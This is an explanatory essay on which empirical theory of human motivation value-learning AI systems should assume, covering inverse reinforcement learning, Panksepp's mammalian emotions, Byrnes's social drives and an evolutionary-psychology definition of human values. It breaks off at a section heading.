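# Which empirical theory of human motivation value-learning systems should assume

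## What a value-learning system must assume about people

Value-learning AI systems infer what people value from evidence, mostly from what they do and say, instead of working toward a goal that their designers fixed in advance. Suppose a person anonymously sends fifty pounds to a stranger in another city. The giver could care how the stranger fares, but may instead want the pleasant feeling that follows a gift, be obeying a religious duty to give in secret, or be trying to quiet some old guilt. The giver might even expect the secret to leak and hope to look better when it does. Every one of these motives produces the same bank transfer, but what a helpful system should do next depends on which one is real. For example, a giver who cares about the stranger would want to know that the money would do more good as a rent payment, while a giver fulfilling a duty may not.

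Designers make assumptions about human motivation before a learning system observes anyone, and those assumptions determine which of these readings the system can reach. Two families of theory could supply these assumptions. Reductive evolutionary accounts treat the variety of human goals as expressions of a few evolved drives. Pluralist frameworks list several distinct values and hold that none reduces to another.

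### From choices to a reward function

The usual technical form of value learning is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer, from behaviour, the reward function that would explain it. The idea came from control theory, where Kalman worked in 1964 on recovering an objective from optimal behaviour, according to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022). Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought it into AI in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

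The set of all conceivable reward functions is far too large to search without some structure. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Each φ measures one aspect of a situation s, and each w is the weight the person puts on that aspect. Their example was motorway driving, with features such as whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane. Both men could drive, but neither believed he could write down the weights. Their algorithm therefore estimates the weights from demonstrations, but the designer chooses the features. For the anonymous gift, the features might include the stranger's welfare, the giver's savings and the giver's standing with other people.

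Abbeel and Ng also proved that their algorithm finds behaviour that scores about as well as the expert's on the expert's true reward, even if it never recovers the true weights. The algorithm matches how much of each feature the expert accumulates over time, and two drivers who accumulate the same amount of each feature score the same under any weights. This is enough to drive the way the demonstrator does, but it does not establish why the demonstrator drives that way. A system needs that information to help someone in circumstances that nobody has demonstrated. The guarantee also weakens as the true reward departs from anything the listed features can express.

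People do not always choose what they most want, so the learner needs a model of choice as well. The most common one is Boltzmann-rational choice:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × R(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person picks option a, and ∝ means dividing by the total over all options so that the probabilities add up to one. β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. The model describes a person who acts at random when β = 0, and a perfect optimiser as β grows toward infinity. If giving scores one unit higher than keeping the money, the person gives about 73% of the time with β = 1 and about 95% with β = 3. For decisions with many steps, researchers replace an action's immediate reward with its long-run value. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives this version of the formula.

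Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, applied the formula beyond demonstrations to comparisons between two options, a shove that corrects a robot's arm, switching the robot off, and even the state in which people have left a room, such as shoes lined up by the door. In each case they treat the person as having chosen from a set of options, which often nobody has specified. They acknowledge that if the learner is wrong about what else the person could have done, it will draw the wrong conclusion from what the person did. For example, a gift of fifty pounds suggests more generosity from someone who had sixty pounds than from someone who could have given five thousand.

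### Where a theory of motivation enters

A value-learning system makes assumptions about human psychology in its list of features, in the probabilities it starts with, and in how it links what people want to what they choose.

The features determine the hypothesis space, the set of possible reward functions the learner can consider. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a household robot whose owner keeps pushing its arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's features do not include distance from the table, and no weighting of the features it has matches what she wants, so no amount of pushing can teach it. A learner with features for savings and standing alone likewise cannot represent the anonymous giver's concern for the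 stranger. Misspecification of this sort (a mismatch between the learner's model of people and how they choose) can persist however much data the learner receives.

Within the hypothesis space, the learner starts from a prior, which is how probable it takes each hypothesis to be before it sees any behaviour. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the choice model:

P(R | choice) ∝ P(choice | R) × P(R)

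Suppose the giver either cares about the stranger or wants admiration. Giving scores one unit above keeping if the motive is care, and one unit below if it is admiration, since an unsigned gift brings none. With β = 1, the gift has a probability of 0.73 under care and 0.27 under admiration. After seeing the gift, a learner that began with even odds assigns care a probability of 73%. A learner whose designers thought admiration nine times as likely assigns care only 23%, and has to see three such gifts before care becomes the more likely motive. But no number of gifts can separate care from a wish for the pleasant feeling of having given, as long as both predict every observed gift equally well. The odds between those two stay where the prior put them, so that prior is part of a psychological theory, even if nobody has labelled it as one.

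The assumption about how wants lead to choices is the least visible. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases. They point out that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Someone who gives to strangers may want them to prosper and be choosing sensibly, or may want them to suffer and be getting every decision backwards. The observed behaviour can't rule out the second explanation, even if the learner can predict everything the person will do.

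Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the backwards giver. Their argument combines proof with what they call semi-formal reasoning, which depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language. Reversing both the wants and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the reversed account is about as simple as the sensible one. An account in which the person wants nothing and merely behaves as observed is simpler than either. They conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people want or how they plan that no observation can supply.

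Boltzmann-rational choice is an assumption of this kind, and not obviously a good one. It treats errors as random scatter around the best option, but people who put things off or fear losses err repeatedly in the same direction, and the learner will interpret these errors as preferences. The extent of the harm is disputed. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that fitting β to the person accounts for many of the known biases tolerably well. In the Bayesian form of the method, replacing the choice model is technically easy because each model of irrationality just yields a different likelihood, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. It is harder to know which model is true of people. The answer depends partly on the list of features, because any want that a theory of motivation leaves out has to be explained as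 a mistake.

### Why a motive evolved, and what the person wants

Evolutionary theory seems a natural source of the missing assumptions because it explains why people have the motives they have, but using it this way requires separating two kinds of explanation. An ultimate explanation gives the reason a trait evolved, while a proximate explanation gives the mechanism or motive that produces the behaviour now. An ultimate explanation of the gift might be that generous people attracted partners and allies in small groups, where secrets were seldom kept. A proximate explanation might be that the giver read about the stranger's eviction and felt sorry. Both can be true. *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* describes the two kinds of explanation as complementary and warns that researchers have confused them in several areas, including the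 evolution of cooperation.

*Proximate and ultimate causes* (Haig, 2013) recommends dropping the term "ultimate cause" because biologists use it for both a trait's history and its adaptive function. The ambiguity matters little for value learning, since neither the history of a motive nor its function is something the giver wants. Explanations by motives and decisions are proximate, as *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* also classes them, and a reward function is meant to represent what the person wants. A designer who hears that generosity evolved because it attracted allies, and then enters "attract allies" as the feature behind the gift, has used an ultimate explanation where a proximate one is needed.

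On the proximate side, motives also differ from values. A motive is whatever moves a person to act, whether or not the person endorses it. A value, as psychologists use the word, is a broad goal that a person considers important across situations and uses as a standard for judging actions; the best-known account is Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Someone who gives out of guilt has a motive they might gladly be rid of, and someone who values generosity may still give nothing this month. Choices alone yield at most a revealed preference, a preference inferred from what the person picked, which can come from a motive or a value. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) arranges the terms in layers: values are the most general, goals are what values become in a particular context, and preferences are priorities among the options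 at hand. Under this scheme, an observer who sees only the choice is two steps away from the value.

### How much an evolutionary theory claims

People who say human goals are "really" evolutionary may mean any of three things, and the differences matter a lot for a value-learning system.

The boldest claim is that people pursue inclusive fitness itself, meaning genetic success through their own offspring and through relatives. A reward function built on this claim has inclusive fitness as its only feature. An anonymous gift to an unrelated stranger lowers the score, and so does contraception, so the learner must count both as errors. Few evolutionary psychologists would accept this claim. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped to found the discipline: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers."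 Human taste buds, for example, suited an environment in which calories were scarce. If they tracked fitness, people on a diet of cheeseburgers would start to find lettuce delicious. An essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects the writing of the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the same point about anger, which exists because angry ancestors had more children, even though people who get angry after being punched are not trying to have children.

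The fitness claim also rests on a confusion about evidence. One research programme looked for correlations between people's current behaviour and how many offspring they currently have. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, objected that calling a trait an adaptation makes a claim about its design, namely that the trait spread because it did something better than the alternatives did. The number of children a particular person has does not bear directly on that claim. If Symons is right, even a perfect correlation between generosity and family size today would not show what generosity is for, let alone what generous people want.

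A more moderate claim is that people want a few things that once served fitness, such as status, safety or the care of kin, and want them for their own sake whether or not they still serve it. This survives the objection about taste buds because it puts these things themselves into the reward function, not their evolutionary purpose. Its weak point is that the learner must explain the gift using a short list of features. The learner can interpret the gift correctly if the list includes sympathy for strangers, but will interpret it as a bid for status if the list contains only status, safety and the care of kin.

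The weakest claim is that evolution explains where many human goals came from. Hardly anyone disputes this, and it places no limit on the features. It may help with the prior by suggesting which goals nearly everyone is likely to have, but it is compatible with any number of distinct goals, including ones that people acquired from their parents, their religion or a book. Only the claims about fitness and about a few drives are reductive, and many arguments in this area go wrong by defending the claim about origins and then designing a system around one of the reductive claims. Armstrong and Mindermann briefly touch on the problem when they consider whether one could obtain a prior over planners by reinterpreting human biases as good solutions to ancestral problems. Part of their reply is that this would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's goals, "which is certainly not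 the case".

### Whether goals evolved and whether they are few

Whether human motives evolved is therefore a separate question from whether they are few. A theory can hold that natural selection left people with dozens of independent motives, or it can posit a single motive without reference to evolution, as the old doctrine that everyone seeks pleasure does. So evidence that a motive evolved does not support a short list, and evidence for a long list does not count against evolution.

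A framework is pluralist, then, if it contains several irreducible values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, define monism as the view that a single value explains the value of everything else, and pluralism as the view that several things, such as love, knowledge and justice, are good in themselves. They call Schwartz's theory "ultimately monistic" because it resolves conflicts among values by ranking them. That criterion seems too strict to be useful here. By the same reasoning, every weighted sum is monist because it converts all its features into one number, so every inverse reinforcement learner of the usual type would be monist too. It is better to separate the question of whether the list of wants has several irreducible entries from the question of whether a person trades those entries off at steady rates. Schwartz's theory is pluralist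 on the first question, and the formula R = w·φ makes an assumption only about the second. The distinction between monism and pluralism is evidently hard to apply in practice. When Smart and colleagues sorted alignment papers into the two categories, their annotators agreed only 54% of the time.

Alignment researchers have also sorted theories of human values by complexity, meaning how long a description of human wants each theory needs. Theories at the simple end posit two drives, survival and reproduction, or a single desire for pleasure, or nine basic emotions. At the complex end, a person's values are a matrix of associations between reward and every concept the person has. Yudkowsky's view is near the complex end, since he holds that any short verbal description will miss much of what people want. Sezener's proposal is also near that end, since it allows the reward function to be arbitrarily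 complex. It would look for the simplest pair of programs, one for the wants and one for the agent, that reproduces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's backwards giver is a problem for that search. Reductive accounts and pluralist lists are closer in complexity than the dispute between them suggests, because even a list of ten or twenty values is a very short description of a person. Researchers also distinguish theories in which values exist inside the brain and cause behaviour from theories in which they exist only in behaviour, such as choice or approval.

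Much of the field has not explicitly chosen any of these theories. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The second figure partly reflects their sample, which they gathered by collecting work that cited four well-known papers on training models with human feedback. Such work inherently deals with preferences. Still, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes the preference-based approach as dominant in both the theory and the practice of alignment.

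McKinlay and colleagues reviewed a different sample, 172 papers from a search that ended in November 2023, and their screening favoured papers that tried to define value alignment. Even in these papers, they found that definitions were "diverse and often shallow" and that authors used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. Most of the papers that interpret values at all base their interpretation on Schwartz's theory. McKinlay and colleagues attribute this to the evidence for the theory and to its structure, which is easy to implement in a machine. They add that researchers have hardly explored whether other theories would work better.

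## Seven mammalian emotions as a starting assumption

Young mammals of many species, including humans, cry when their mothers leave. In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), Sarma and Hay proposed that value learning should build on such similarities. A learner needs some prior about what people want, and Sarma and Hay suggest taking it from seven emotional systems that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp described in mammalian brains. These systems are different from the seven evolved social motives that psychologists have surveyed in 42 countries. The proposal is closest to the moderate evolutionary claim that people have a few drives that once served fitness and now motivate them directly.

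### Panksepp's seven systems

Panksepp wrote the names of the systems in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words. FEAR, for example, means a particular circuit together with the behaviour and feeling it produces, while people use the word "fear" much more broadly. The table follows Sarma and Hay's summary.

| System | Function | Claimed brain basis |
|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Drives exploration and enables the other systems | Dopamine pathways linked to the ventral tegmental area and nucleus accumbens |
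| RAGE | Directs attack at a specific threat | Medial amygdala, medial hypothalamus, periaqueductal gray |
| FEAR | Makes the animal freeze, and later perhaps flee | Central amygdala, anterior and medial hypothalamus, dorsal periaqueductal gray |
| LUST | Drives courtship and reproduction | Anterior and ventromedial hypothalamus |
| CARE | Produces tenderness toward offspring and other loved ones | Ventromedial hypothalamus, oxytocin system |
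| PANIC/GRIEF | Makes separation painful, which pushes the animal back toward others | Periaqueductal gray, ventral septal area, anterior cingulate |
| PLAY | Helps young animals form bonds and learn skills | Midline thalamus, though researchers have located it less precisely |

Nearly all these regions lie deep in the brain, beneath the neocortex, the outer layer that grew so large in humans. Some regions are also shared between emotions. The ventromedial hypothalamus appears under both LUST and CARE, so a learner could not tell from activity there which of the two was at work without much finer measurement.

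Sarma and Hay divide what people call human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. They regard many of the things people call values as "derived entities" that human thought and history produced. Only the mammalian values go into the starting assumption, and the learner works out the rest by observation. They imagine a system with a mammalian core that analyses all digitised literature and cinema and gradually forms a more nuanced model of human society. They call the division informal, and they built no learner to test it.

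The seven systems could be part of a machine's model of people, or they could be the machine's own motives. Sarma and Hay move between these roles, and they take up the second when they describe desirable behaviour as "mammalian values merged with AI cognition". A model of people needs RAGE, because people get angry and a learner without it would have to find some other reason why they slam doors. But few designers would want a household robot that acts out of anger. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) discuss the proposal in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* and suggest screening human rewards before copying any of them, to leave out aggression and power-seeking.

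### Fewer examples and fewer mistakes

Sarma and Hay argue that the prior would make learning more efficient. A learner that starts closer to the truth needs fewer examples and does less damage if it acts while it learns. They add that a good prior might make practical some safety methods that would otherwise need too much computation.

Bayes' theorem gives a rough estimate of how many observations a good prior saves. Suppose each choice the learner sees is about 2.7 times as probable under the true account of a person's wants as under any rival account, as it was for the anonymous gifts with β = 1. If the true account starts with probability p, it becomes more likely than not after n choices, where n is the smallest whole number above ln((1 − p)/p). A learner that starts the true account at one in a thousand needs seven choices. It needs only three if a good prior raises that probability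 to one in ten, but fourteen if a misleading prior lowers it to one in a million. Raising the starting probability a hundredfold therefore saves four observations here, which matters little when observations are easy to get and a lot when each one means losing a pet.

Sarma and Hay give the example of a household robot that prepares the meals. It correctly infers that the family's cat or dog is nutritious but does not recognise what the animal means to the family, so it serves the pet for dinner. The robot has no malice towards the family; its designers left something out. A robot with CARE in its model could at least represent the family's attachment. But CARE does not specify which animals the family is attached to, so the robot would still have to learn this about the household before cooking. Sarma and Hay point out that the line between pets and food is far from obvious, especially on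 a farm, where one animal may be both.

The seven systems also leave out hunger. *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* (Panksepp, 2011) distinguishes emotional feelings from "homeostatic" ones such as hunger and thirst, and from sensory pleasures and displeasures. The seven systems cover only the emotional feelings. A robot whose hypothesis space contained only these systems could represent a family's love for its dog, but not its desire for dinner. Hunger and taste are easy to add, but the starting assumption would then include more than the seven emotions.

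In Sarma and Hay's other dinner example, one friend wants Indian food for the spice and the other wants Italian for the noodles, so a Thai restaurant suits both. The example comes from a school of negotiation that separates people's positions from the values behind them. Sarma and Hay suggest that many conflicts between cultures could have the same form, and that a highly capable AI might find the shared values.

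The example shows that asking for reasons can turn up a better option. It is weaker evidence that the reasons are mammalian emotions, since a taste for spice or noodles is a sensory pleasure and not one of the seven. The example also depends on the reasons being flexible. If the first friend chose the Indian restaurant because its kitchen follows a religious rule about meat, a Thai restaurant might not be acceptable. Tracing that rule back to CARE for the parents who taught it would make things worse, because it leaves out what the rule allows the friend to eat. The learner might then conclude that any dinner that pleased the parents would be fine.

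### The dispute over the circuits

Panksepp's main evidence came from stimulating animals' brains with electricity. Stimulating particular deep sites produces organised emotional behaviour, with similar fear responses in rats, cats and primates. Animals will work to switch some of these currents on and others off. Deep sites need less current than the neocortex does, and people report matching feelings when surgeons stimulate comparable places. Panksepp also found that rats still play after losing the neocortex early in life. *Affect before diagnosis* (White, 2026), a psychiatrist's defence of this research, describes a class in which sixteen graduate students watched pairs of rats for half an hour and tried to pick out the one with no cortex. Twelve chose the wrong rat, usually because the one without a cortex seemed more interested in the world.

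This is good evidence that some motivation is innate and that people share it with other mammals. It is much weaker evidence about what adults value, because a rat that plays without a cortex reveals little about wants that the cortex helped to form. Panksepp accepted that researchers can learn very little from animals about how people reflect on their lives.

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux disputes the claim about feelings. In White's summary, LeDoux and Brown hold that the deep circuits work nonconsciously and that the cortex produces conscious emotion. According to a commentary on *The Affective Core of the Self*, they go too far in requiring an abstract representation of oneself for an experience to count as an emotion. The disagreement matters less for predicting choices, since LeDoux and Brown accept that these circuits drive behaviour, than for deciding which behaviour reflects something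 a person cares about. White reports that stimulating one deep region in Parkinson's patients caused some to laugh with real amusement and others to cry without feeling sad, so a learner that treated all crying as a sign of grief would misjudge the patients who cried.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett raises a more serious objection to the proposal. In her view, the brain constructs emotions, partly by applying concepts to bodily arousal. If anger and grief are constructed this way, there may not be seven ready-made features to put into a prior. White replies that Barrett and Panksepp may be describing different levels of the same system. That could be true, but a designer would still have to choose a level, and the seven systems would no longer be the obvious choice.

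Even people sympathetic to Panksepp do not insist on seven emotions. White considers Panksepp's core findings unrefuted but says "exactly seven" is almost certainly an artifact of how far the research happened to get. *Affective Neuronal Selection* builds on Panksepp's work and proposes a fuller list. Rolls, in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, rejects the idea of a few basic emotions and classifies emotions by the specific reward or punishment involved, how it comes about, and what the animal can do about it.

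In *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), Sarma, Hay and the psychologist Adam Safron called for a programme to replicate the main findings behind any neuropsychology of human values. They suggested theories of emotion as a good place to start, citing Barrett's criticism that the existing literature may rest on questionable readings of studies that do not generalise well. Replication would help establish whether the circuits exist, but not whether anyone can work out an adult's values from them.

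### Rebuilding fairness, duty and a love of mathematics

Sarma and Hay treat the seven emotions as starting points from which a person's values develop. This is better than the simplest approach, which would make each emotion a feature and estimate its weight for each person. Even if Panksepp was right about all seven, that approach would fail quickly, because two people with the same weights could follow different religions, and no adjustment of the weights would reveal which days either of them fasts. Sarma and Hay do not explain how values develop from the emotions, but a workshop paper from the same period does.

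Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, starts from the difference between reward and value in reinforcement learning. Reward is the immediate signal, and the value of a situation is the reward an agent can expect to reach from it. No animal can perceive its own lifetime fitness, so evolution favours reward functions that pay for things which tended to raise fitness in the past. The animal then learns what leads to those rewards. A standard rule for this kind of learning is:

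V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the current estimate of situation s's value, r is the reward that follows, s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount on future value, and α is the learning rate. Suppose a child lights a candle at a shrine and always gets a hug worth 1 from her grandmother, with nothing of note afterward. With α = 0.5, the value of lighting the candle rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The walk to the shrine then gains value too, because it leads to the candle.

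Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards. The concepts take on a positive or negative feeling, and people come to value them for their own sake. This theory could help predict what people would want in new circumstances. For example, American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land. A learner that had recorded only this preference would predict that landowners would demand that aeroplanes keep out. If it also modelled why they wanted control, it could predict that most would put up with planes, which took little from them and made a new kind of travel possible.

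Curiosity about mathematics is the easiest of the three to derive from the seven emotions. SEEKING already covers exploration, and Sotala describes a simulation by Singh and colleagues that suggests why exploration might be rewarding in itself. The simulated agents could do nothing to raise their fitness during the first half of their lives, but the best reward function still rewarded them for practising simple behaviours that they needed later. This doesn't explain why one person explores prime numbers and another explores birdsong. It also creates a risk of confusing the reward with the thing the person wants. White notes that SEEKING can attach to gambling, so a learner that inferred that a mathematician wanted SEEKING itself could offer gambling instead of mathematics.

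Fairness is harder to explain with these emotions. RAGE might explain why a child protests at getting the smaller slice of cake, and animals at play take turns being dominant and submissive. Neither explains why someone would hand back the larger slice or object when a stranger is cheated. CARE comes closer, but it favours loved ones, and a fair parent running a children's party has to stop her own child from taking extra cake. The learner would need a concept of an equal or deserved share, and an explanation of why an unfair share bothers a person who loses nothing by it.

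Religious duty depends even more on what a person has learned. Sotala cites psychologist Jonathan Haidt's example of temples in Orissa, India. Dogs and foreigners may come near the entrance, bathed worshippers may enter the courtyard, and only the Brahmin priest may enter the inner sanctum. Children who grow up with these rules form concepts of purity that later make ideas such as sacredness and asceticism feel natural. Innate emotions may give the rules their force, but they don't determine who may enter which part of the temple.

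Biologists understand something like this process in songbirds. A young bird memorises its tutor's song and then practises it. Mineault and colleagues explain that the bird's dopamine neurons fire in bursts when its own song sounds better than expected, and their activity dips when it sounds worse. The bird's reward therefore depends partly on a standard it learned from another bird. Someone who fully understood the innate machinery could predict that the bird would try to match its tutor, but would have to hear the tutor to know the song. Mineault and colleagues say it is "an open question" how people get from innate rewards to learned ones.

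A learner that wanted to rebuild adult values would therefore need the complete list of innate rewards, the rule by which people learn from them, and a good deal of each person's history. If g stands for the innate rewards, h for a possible history and V for the adult's values, its prior is:

P(V) = Σₕ P(V | g, h) × P(h)

The sum runs over every history the person might have had. Even if g is short and the learner knows it exactly, these histories vary so much that the prior still covers an enormous range of values. So shared circuits do not give the learner a simple starting reward for an adult, because most of the complexity that the short list seemed to remove remains in the person's history. The circuits may still rule out values that no upbringing could produce, and reading a culture's books, as in Sarma and Hay's thought experiment, would narrow down the histories.

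Sotala's account has a similar weakness. It allows any of a person's concepts to be a value, so it is consistent with people valuing fairness and duty but does not predict that they will. Sotala acknowledges that the account is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and does not fully explain why people act against desires they endorse.

### From seven systems to dozens of drives

Later work has moved toward longer lists. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) offers a revised division of human values that keeps Panksepp's seven emotions, suggests adding curiosity and the acquisition of skills, and includes reward systems with "human-specific elaborations", such as group affiliation, storytelling and gift giving. In this division, the remaining values come from deliberation and culture. With the original list, a learner would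 have to interpret an anonymous gift to a stranger as CARE directed beyond its usual objects, whereas with the revised list it could treat giving itself as rewarding. That fits people better, but the paper presents the division as one possibility among several and reports no evidence that the human additions are innate. Without some test for what belongs on the list, a designer could explain any common behaviour by adding an entry for it.

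In *Social drives 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) says that people probably have dozens of innate drives. He places them in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and holds that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch. This makes social drives hard to explain, because genes can build a crude detector for a face or a skittering spider but cannot specify in advance a learned thought such as "Jun told me that Xiu likes me", and such thoughts plainly affect how people feel.

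Byrnes's proposed solution is a circuit that responds to what another person seems to be feeling. Its effect depends on whether you see that person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether they are thinking about you. A friend's happiness produces "Sympathy Reward", and a friend's good opinion of you produces "Approval Reward". The circuit also rewards seeing enemies suffer and picking fights with them. Just imagining these situations can trigger the rewards. The anonymous giver could get Sympathy Reward from picturing the stranger's relief, and some Approval Reward from picturing how people would admire the gift if they knew.

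Byrnes separates drives, which are circuits that produce reward, from desires, which are learned concepts that people want as ends in themselves. Imagined approval may have helped teach the giver to care about strangers, but the giver may now simply want the stranger to keep the flat, so a learner should not conclude that the giver wants admiration. Sympathy Reward can also mislead a learner. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to see, so people sometimes look away or find reasons to think the friend is fine. An observer who saw only this behaviour could mistake it for indifference.

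Byrnes's theory goes further toward explaining fairness than Panksepp's seven emotions do, but it has gaps. A reader of *Social drives 2*, the next post in the series, objected that a wish for approval could keep people enforcing a norm but could not make them start, because punishing others wins approval only where people already expect it. Byrnes replied that punishment could begin with ordinary conflicts of interest. If one sister wants pizza and the other is pushing for sushi, the first may start to treat the second as an enemy. Once everyone has noticed that people get angry at those who do things they dislike, getting angry at a cheat becomes a way to show that you value honesty. The reader found this plausible, but it is only an account of how fairness could arise, and Byrnes had not worked out how someone comes to treat a friend as an enemy.

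The biology is also uncertain. In an earlier series on brain-like AI, Byrnes cites rodent studies in which groups of neurons in the hypothalamus control innate social reactions, but complains that the literature on such regions is thin. As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has found the neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy. *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which introduced the circuit in 2024, describes its specific examples of social instincts as speculative and "oversimplified at best". Byrnes also mainly wants to find drives that designers could build into an AI so that it cares about people, whereas Sarma and Hay originally wanted to supply a prior for a system that studies people.

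Even so, Byrnes and Sotala disagree about whether a value can outlast the reward that created it, and a value learner would need the answer. Suppose the grandmother dies and the hugs stop, but the granddaughter keeps lighting the candle. Sotala allows that a value can outlast its reward, so the candle may now matter to her for itself. Byrnes holds that a desire fades unless it keeps predicting reward, so something must still be rewarding her, perhaps the thought of how pleased her grandmother would have been. Both accounts fit her weekly visits to the shrine, but they could differ on whether she would still want to go if that thought stopped pleasing her.

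## Evolutionary psychology as the definition of human values

Sarma and Hay used a few evolved emotions as a starting guess about people and relied on observation for the rest. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (Dearnaley, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong that December, goes further and proposes using evolutionary psychology to define what a value learner is trying to learn. Evolutionary psychology studies minds and behaviour as products of natural selection.

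### Adaptations as the target

Dearnaley imagines AI systems that already want to learn human values and ask what "human values" means. The long-standing answer is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", in which the AI predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, then acts on the desires that converge. Dearnaley objects that nobody can tell whether this process converges, or whether it has only one possible end point, and proposes instead to define human values as the evolved adaptations that people have about outcomes. Dearnaley's examples include a liking for flowers, seashores, temperatures around 24°C, truth, honesty and a certain amount of freedom.

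Some of these adaptations, such as wanting all the money in every bank vault in town, serve a person's own inclusive fitness. Others are evolved compromises that let unrelated people live together, such as accepting that the money belongs to someone else and that society punishes robbers. Fairness is one of these compromises, so Dearnaley concludes that a system should look after every member of society equally, and that society now includes all of humanity.

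This definition goes further than the claim that evolution explains where many goals came from, because it excludes any want that is not an adaptation. It differs from the earlier claim about fitness and does not require a short list of drives. The granddaughter who still lights a candle at the shrine probably has an evolved attachment to her family and an evolved readiness to learn from her elders, but lighting candles is not an adaptation. Dearnaley allows adaptations to depend on circumstances, so if people who grow up in danger reliably give more weight to social cohesion, that tendency could count as a value. But it is hard to see how any rule like this would make lighting the candle a value. A system that applied the definition literally would have to treat lighting the candle as a means to something else, and might offer her a different way to feel close to her family.

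Evolved moral intuitions also do not rank every outcome. Dearnaley describes them as a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves other pairs unranked. A utility function U, by contrast, gives every outcome a number. If x ≻ y means that the intuitions rank x above y, then U is compatible with them when:

U(x) > U(y) whenever x ≻ y

Suppose a system has to rank eleven possible futures. Humanity dies out in one of them and survives in the other ten, which differ in how they balance individual rights against group cohesion. The intuitions put extinction last and leave the other ten unranked. This rules out ten of every eleven possible rankings, including the most dangerous ones, but leaves 10!, or 3,628,800.

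Dearnaley accepts this looseness, since societies do settle such trade-offs differently and evolutionary theory suggests that a flexible species would. It is a bigger problem for the learner, because inverse reinforcement learning usually gives every outcome a score, so it will rank the ten futures on some basis other than the definition.

### The craving for sugar

The proposal also offers a "theory of errors", an account of when people are wrong about what they want. It is based on mismatch, the gap between the environment that shaped a trait and the one people live in now. According to Dearnaley, human adaptations suit Stone Age hunter-gatherers on the African savannah best, farmers less well, and industrial societies least, because people have had less time to adapt to the later ways of life. For example, a love of sugar and fat was useful when both were scarce, but now gives people diabetes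 and heart attacks.

Suppose a household system cooks for a man with early diabetes who chooses cake over fruit on most evenings. The system could satisfy his craving, or it could cook for the tastes he would have if evolution had fully adapted him to a world of cheap cake. It could also seek a compromise, or help him get a drug that weakens the craving.

The learner first has to work out what his choices reveal. Let b stand for a push toward cake that he would disown on reflection. With β = 1, the choice model becomes:

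P(cake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(cake) − R(fruit) + b]))

His choices imply that cake is worth one unit more to him than fruit if b = 0, but one unit less if b = 2. Mismatch gives the learner a reason to include b for sugar and to expect it to be positive. It does not show how large b is, and watching more dinners will not help, because only the sum affects what he picks. Asking him might help, as would noticing that he tells the system each morning not to buy cake.

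Nobody has tastes fully adapted to modern food. Someone who did might find cake sickly and lentils delicious, and a system that served this imaginary person would give lentils to a man who dislikes them. Dearnaley doesn't recommend this. Evolutionary psychology predicts best when a species is in balance with its environment, and Dearnaley concedes that it "doesn't really answer this question" when the species is out of balance.

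Dearnaley instead looks to existing societies, which let people do as they like when little is at stake and use warning labels, nagging and shame as the stakes rise. Most people want some of this pressure, since they like sugar but do not want to die. So the system should discuss with people what they would choose if they knew more, thought faster and were also "more evolved", though perhaps only to a limited extent. A commenter pointed out that this continues coherent extrapolated volition rather than replacing it, and Dearnaley agreed that calling the post an alternative was an oversimplification.

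Evolutionary mismatch is also a poor guide to which wants are errors. If generosity evolved because it attracted allies, an anonymous gift to a stranger in another city is as much a mismatch as the cake is, and a giver fully adapted to city life might keep the fifty pounds. Few givers would want a system to correct their generosity. The difference is that the giver endorses the gift on reflection, while the man with diabetes does not endorse eating the cake, and facts about our evolutionary past do not establish this difference.

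### Conflict, dominance and the tribe

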